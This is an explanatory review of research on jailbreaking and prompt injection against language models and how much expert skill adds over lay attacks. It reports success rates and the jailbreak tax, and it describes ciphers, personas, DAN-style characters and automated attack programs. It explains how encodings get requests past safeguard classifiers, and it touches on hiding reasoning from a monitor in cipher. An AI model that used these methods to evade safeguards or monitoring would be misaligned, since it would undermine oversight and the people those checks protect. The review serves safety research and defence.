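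Adapting a prompt doesn't require expertise either. Novices in Yu and colleagues' study changed their wording after refusals, and in PAIR and TAP a language model rewrites the prompts without a person's help.

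## What expert skill adds

Adapting a prompt takes no special expertise, but specialists do better in some tests. Their advantage seems to come mainly from knowing which public techniques to combine and from the work they put into getting past safeguard classifiers.

### What early red-teamers said they did

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and discussed it openly online. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when professional red teams for language models barely existed. The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses), an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

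Inie and colleagues sorted the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The list includes Base64, ROT13 and unusual tokens alongside persuasion, DAN and asking for another answer. One professional's team started with a formal method from academic research, then went back to doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

Most participants worked by trial and error and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They relied on intuition about what a model would do and borrowed freely from each other. Most had no systematic way to record their prompts and results, though many thought they should.

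They also described their prompts as fragile because developers kept blocking them, sometimes from one week to the next. Inie and colleagues note that specific techniques often go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. An expert who understands why a template worked can build another when it stops working, while someone who only copied it has to wait for a new one.

These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. They record what people believed about their own attacks on models older than GPT-4, and don't measure how often the attacks worked. The researchers also started with the people most active in public, so the sample leaves out anyone who kept their methods secret.

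### Random and expert-guided combinations

Timm and colleagues measured how much an expert's judgement adds. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks: 23 ways of presenting a request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill; 21 additions, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority; 17 transformations, such as ciphers; and six fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

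A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer specified another 500, choosing which additions, transformations and follow-ups to use with each of 23 ways of presenting a request. Both sets covered the 23 ways about equally, so the expert couldn't do better just by favouring one of them.

Each combination then went through three rounds of tests. In the first, it had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In the second, it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. The remaining combinations were tested on all 72 requests in the area, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

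| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert-guided set was half the size of the random set. An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

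If the expert's choices moved many combinations from just below the 75% threshold to just above it, the number of universal jailbreaks would rise far more than the average success rate. A 12-fold or 26-fold increase in that number therefore doesn't mean that the expert's prompts were 12 or 26 times as effective.

Much of the expert's skill lay in knowing which building blocks to leave out. Timm and colleagues estimated each block's effect by comparing random combinations with and without it. The five blocks that the expert favoured most, relative to the random program, all raised the success rate. Five that the program used and the expert avoided lowered it or made almost no difference. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in at least three of the five areas, while the random program's tended to work in only one.

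To see whether the expert had found different weaknesses, Timm and colleagues took the ten pairings of the two vulnerable models with the five areas. They compared the average success rates of the two searches in each pairing using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairings, and d is the difference between a pairing's ranks in the random and expert-guided searches. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, since every d is then zero, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With ten pairings and no ties, the reported value of 0.93 means that the squared differences add up to about 12, compared with 330 for a complete reversal. Most pairings must therefore have kept their rank or moved by only one or two places.

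Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't uncover new ones. However, the expert had little chance to find new ones, because both searches used the same 67 blocks and attacks couldn't be changed in response to the model's replies. An expert who could invent a technique or adapt to a refusal might have found other weaknesses. The study also had only one red-teamer, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between experts.

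The random search is a poor stand-in for a lay user because specialists had already collected the blocks, mostly from public sources, adapted them and written software to combine them. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search with these tools would cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they warn that these are not absolute prices for an attacker without the tools.

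Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although Timm and colleagues report that the expert's choices raised the average success rate on every model. They ran the first round on these models at a medium reasoning level, which should, if anything, have made them easier to attack.

But finding no universal combination among 1,000 random ones doesn't mean that none exist. If one in 10,000 were universal, there would be 10,000 among 100 million combinations, but a search of this size would still find none about 90% of the time. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successes identified by human labels and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes.

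### What specialists build against classifiers

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what specialists submit when a developer asks them to break a protected model. This Anthropic study uses 28 jailbreaks. Some came through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and others came from expert red-teamers at organisations such as the UK and US government AI institutes. The rest were already public. The table counts them using the study's catalogue of the mechanisms in each jailbreak.

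| Source | Jailbreaks | Ciphers | Two or more mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Red-teaming organisations | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Published papers and posts | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Of the 20 jailbreaks from the bounty and the organisations, 14 use ciphers, one uses a many-shot pattern, and none uses an optimised suffix. Five include a persona, and one of these pairs a cipher with a DAN-style character. The specialists therefore still used lay techniques, combining them with technical ones.

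The set isn't a survey of what specialists do, because Anthropic's researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques. Attackers had developed many of them against safeguards for biological weapons, and people who enter a bounty submit the kinds of attack it pays for.

Ciphers make up a large share of the specialists' jailbreaks, although ready-made ciphers almost always failed in Franco's tests of Claude models. The difference may be that Franco's tests used simple, well-known codes, while most of the specialists' ciphers were more elaborate. Even so, Zhu and colleagues say that most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers.

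Safeguard classifiers give attackers a reason to use encodings. Suppose a separate classifier checks every exchange for the endings of detective novels. A user can get the model to play a retired detective and name the murderer, but the question and the answer are still in plain English. Because the classifier only labels the text, it can block the exchange even though the role-play worked on the model.

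A cipher can get the exchange past the classifier if the model is better than the classifier at decoding it. The answer may need to be encoded as well as the question.

A model can decode a hidden request and then refuse it, so an attacker may also add a persona or another reason to comply. Hiding the request and giving a reason to comply deal with different safeguards, which helps explain why 14 of the 20 specialist jailbreaks use more than one mechanism.

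Timm and colleagues recommend that developers also monitor a model's reasoning and internal activations, which may show that the model has decoded an encoded question even if a text filter can't read it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against a deployed classifier by applying each one to 25 harmful biology requests and counting the exchanges the classifier failed to block. Most jailbreaks got almost no exchanges through. Complex ciphers got 52% to 92% through, but reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by about a third. These figures may overstate how often the ciphers worked as attacks, because an exchange in which the model refused or misread the request contains little for a classifier to block.

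Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifier on three Claude models and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Human testers found the newer classifiers difficult to break. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which no attack got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight test questions. The number of hours measures effort but not skill, since one specialist may find more in 100 hours than people repeating familiar prompts would in 1,000. It also doesn't show how the classifiers would fare against an automated search.

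### The jailbreak tax

Zhu and colleagues express the jailbreak tax, the loss in quality that a jailbreak causes, as a share of the model's normal performance:

tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one. The drop of 25.5 percentage points is about 39% of its original accuracy.

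Zhu and colleagues measured the tax on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. The models would normally answer these questions, so any fall in accuracy came from the jailbreak and not from a refusal. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first or to criticise its own reasoning, and kept the best result.

Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, the tax was 33.1% on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort. Some of this difference comes from the extra thinking, since Opus 4.6 without it had a tax of about 11%, going by the study's accuracy figures.

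Most of the remaining loss came from one test, on laboratory cloning problems, where Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still lost about 25%. It lost about 3.5% on average on the other four tests. A small average loss can therefore hide a large loss on a task that needs many steps of reasoning.

Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, correct decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The tax also tended to be larger when a jailbreak added more tokens to the question.

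Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), whose work Zhu and colleagues summarise, found that models could also struggle to reason in a cipher they translated accurately. An attacker who has a model write its reasoning in cipher to hide it from a monitor may therefore get a worse answer, even if the model reads the cipher perfectly.

The tax also depends on the attack. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary by Zhu and colleagues, the tax was almost zero for many-shot prompting but exceeded 90% in some cases for PAIR and TAP. A likely reason is that rewriting a request can change the question. If a request for the murderer's name becomes a request for a typical detective plot, the model may answer without naming the murderer.

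An expert can reduce the accuracy lost to a jailbreak by choosing how to ask. No single way of asking was best for more than 20.2% of the combinations of model, test and jailbreak. Weaker models often did best when asked for a direct answer, and stronger ones when told to decode the text first. Asking the same way every time would have lowered accuracy by several percentage points on most jailbreaks.

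This kind of skill matters less as the jailbreak tax falls. A clumsy cipher that would have confused Haiku 4.5 may barely slow down Opus 4.6, so an attacker has less need to design one that the model can follow easily. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

The jailbreak tax may last longer in tasks where a model works through many steps with tools. In a preliminary test, nine jailbreaks reduced the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%. ROT13 reduced them by only 1.7%, and Morse code by 60.7%. The researchers told the model to encode its work, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A real monitor could have read the rest, so the test doesn't show how much a successful hidden attack would reduce performance.

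Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their main tests used harmless questions in place of harmful ones. A jailbreak could reduce a model's performance by a different amount on harmful requests, for instance if the model gives deliberately vague answers.

### People against automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether human expertise is still useful now that attacks can be automated. It compared people with a program, although in prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In each scenario, the attacker planted text to divert an AI assistant from its user's task.

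The people and the program faced the same 29 scenarios. The people were entrants in an online competition with more than 500 participants and cash prizes. The program used a language model to revise its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. But this comparison counts many independent attempts by different people and only one run of the program. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have raised the program's success rate considerably, because its results varied a lot between runs.

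The comparison between the program and individuals is much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two people did worse than it.

A low success rate for the average entrant in an open competition is weak evidence of what an expert could do, because many submissions come from beginners or from people who send the same text repeatedly. The contest also gave a prize for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which encouraged people to keep submitting after they had already succeeded.

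The success rate per submission can be misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded when the assistant had no defence and 23.8% succeeded when a detector called PromptGuard protected it. The detector is unlikely to have made the assistant easier to attack, so the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge, how hard they tried and what they had already learned.

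Counting attempts doesn't show whether a person or a program is more efficient, either. A person may need fewer attempts because they think longer about each one, whereas a program can make hundreds with little effort. The answer depends on whether the attacker is short of queries, time or money.

Experts can also pass their understanding of a defence to a program in writing. Against MELON, which runs an assistant twice to detect planted instructions, the program succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B. Its success rate rose to 95% when the researchers supplied full details of the defence.

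For jailbreaks, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards prompts that come closer to success. They gave it the section of each defence's paper that explained the method. The attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Both defences had looked much stronger in their original tests. The results don't show how well people would have done, because the human contest didn't include jailbreaks.

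### The HackerOne contest

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) shows how success varies between people as tasks get harder. In September 2025, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of 504 entrants, 217 solved at least one.

About 98% of these 217 participants solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which required several steps to get past rules about who could see private performance reviews. Of the 74 who solved it, 72 had also solved all the others. Simple tricks, such as putting a request in Base64 or in JSON, a common data format, reliably got past filters.

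The pattern suggests that basic tricks are common knowledge among people who enter such contests, and that skill matters more when an attack needs several steps. But the 98% figure excludes the 287 entrants who solved nothing, some of whom may never have tried. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first challenge. Of the 217, 47 never opened the last challenge, so they may have lacked time or interest rather than ability.

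Bozdemir and colleagues infer skill from how many challenges participants solved, and don't report the participants' training or experience. Nine of the 11 challenges involved extracting hidden data from an application, which is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

### Borrowed strings and plain role play

A novice can use an expert's jailbreak without understanding it. Copied strings worked for some students who attacked Minerva 7B, but copying is less likely to work against a well-defended model. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well, so they usually kept the idea behind a prompt and wrote a new version.

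An unpublished jailbreak is more useful to a novice than a published one. All 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' study work from a template, and the ciphers also need a simple encoding step. Once somebody has written a program to do this, someone else can insert a request and run it. The model would be just as likely to comply as if the jailbreak's inventor had sent the prompt.

The jailbreak supplies the expertise needed to avoid a refusal but not the knowledge needed to use the result, so a novice might still learn less from the answer than an expert would. Someone who doesn't know how a cipher works may not realise that the model has misinterpreted the question, or that asking it to decode the text first could help.

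In the opposite case, an expert uses a framing that anyone could have thought of. One successful prompt from Nasr and colleagues' attack on RPO presents the request as research for a spy thriller about a disillusioned scientist. It contains no cipher or strange tokens. The prompt was written by a model that researchers had trained to break that defence, though a reader who saw only the text would probably guess that a hobbyist had written it.

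The researchers' expertise lay in building a system that could keep producing prompts, learn which ones worked and adjust them to the defence. Role-play is easy to understand and copy, whoever writes it, so the prompt itself is better classed as a lay technique, just as a cipher is still an expert technique when a novice pastes it.

A single successful jailbreak is weak evidence of expertise. In Yu and colleagues' study, some novices also found framings that worked, and a person can get lucky on the first try. Expertise is easier to judge over many attempts, by how often someone succeeds, how many different requests their method works on, and whether they can replace it when the developer blocks it.
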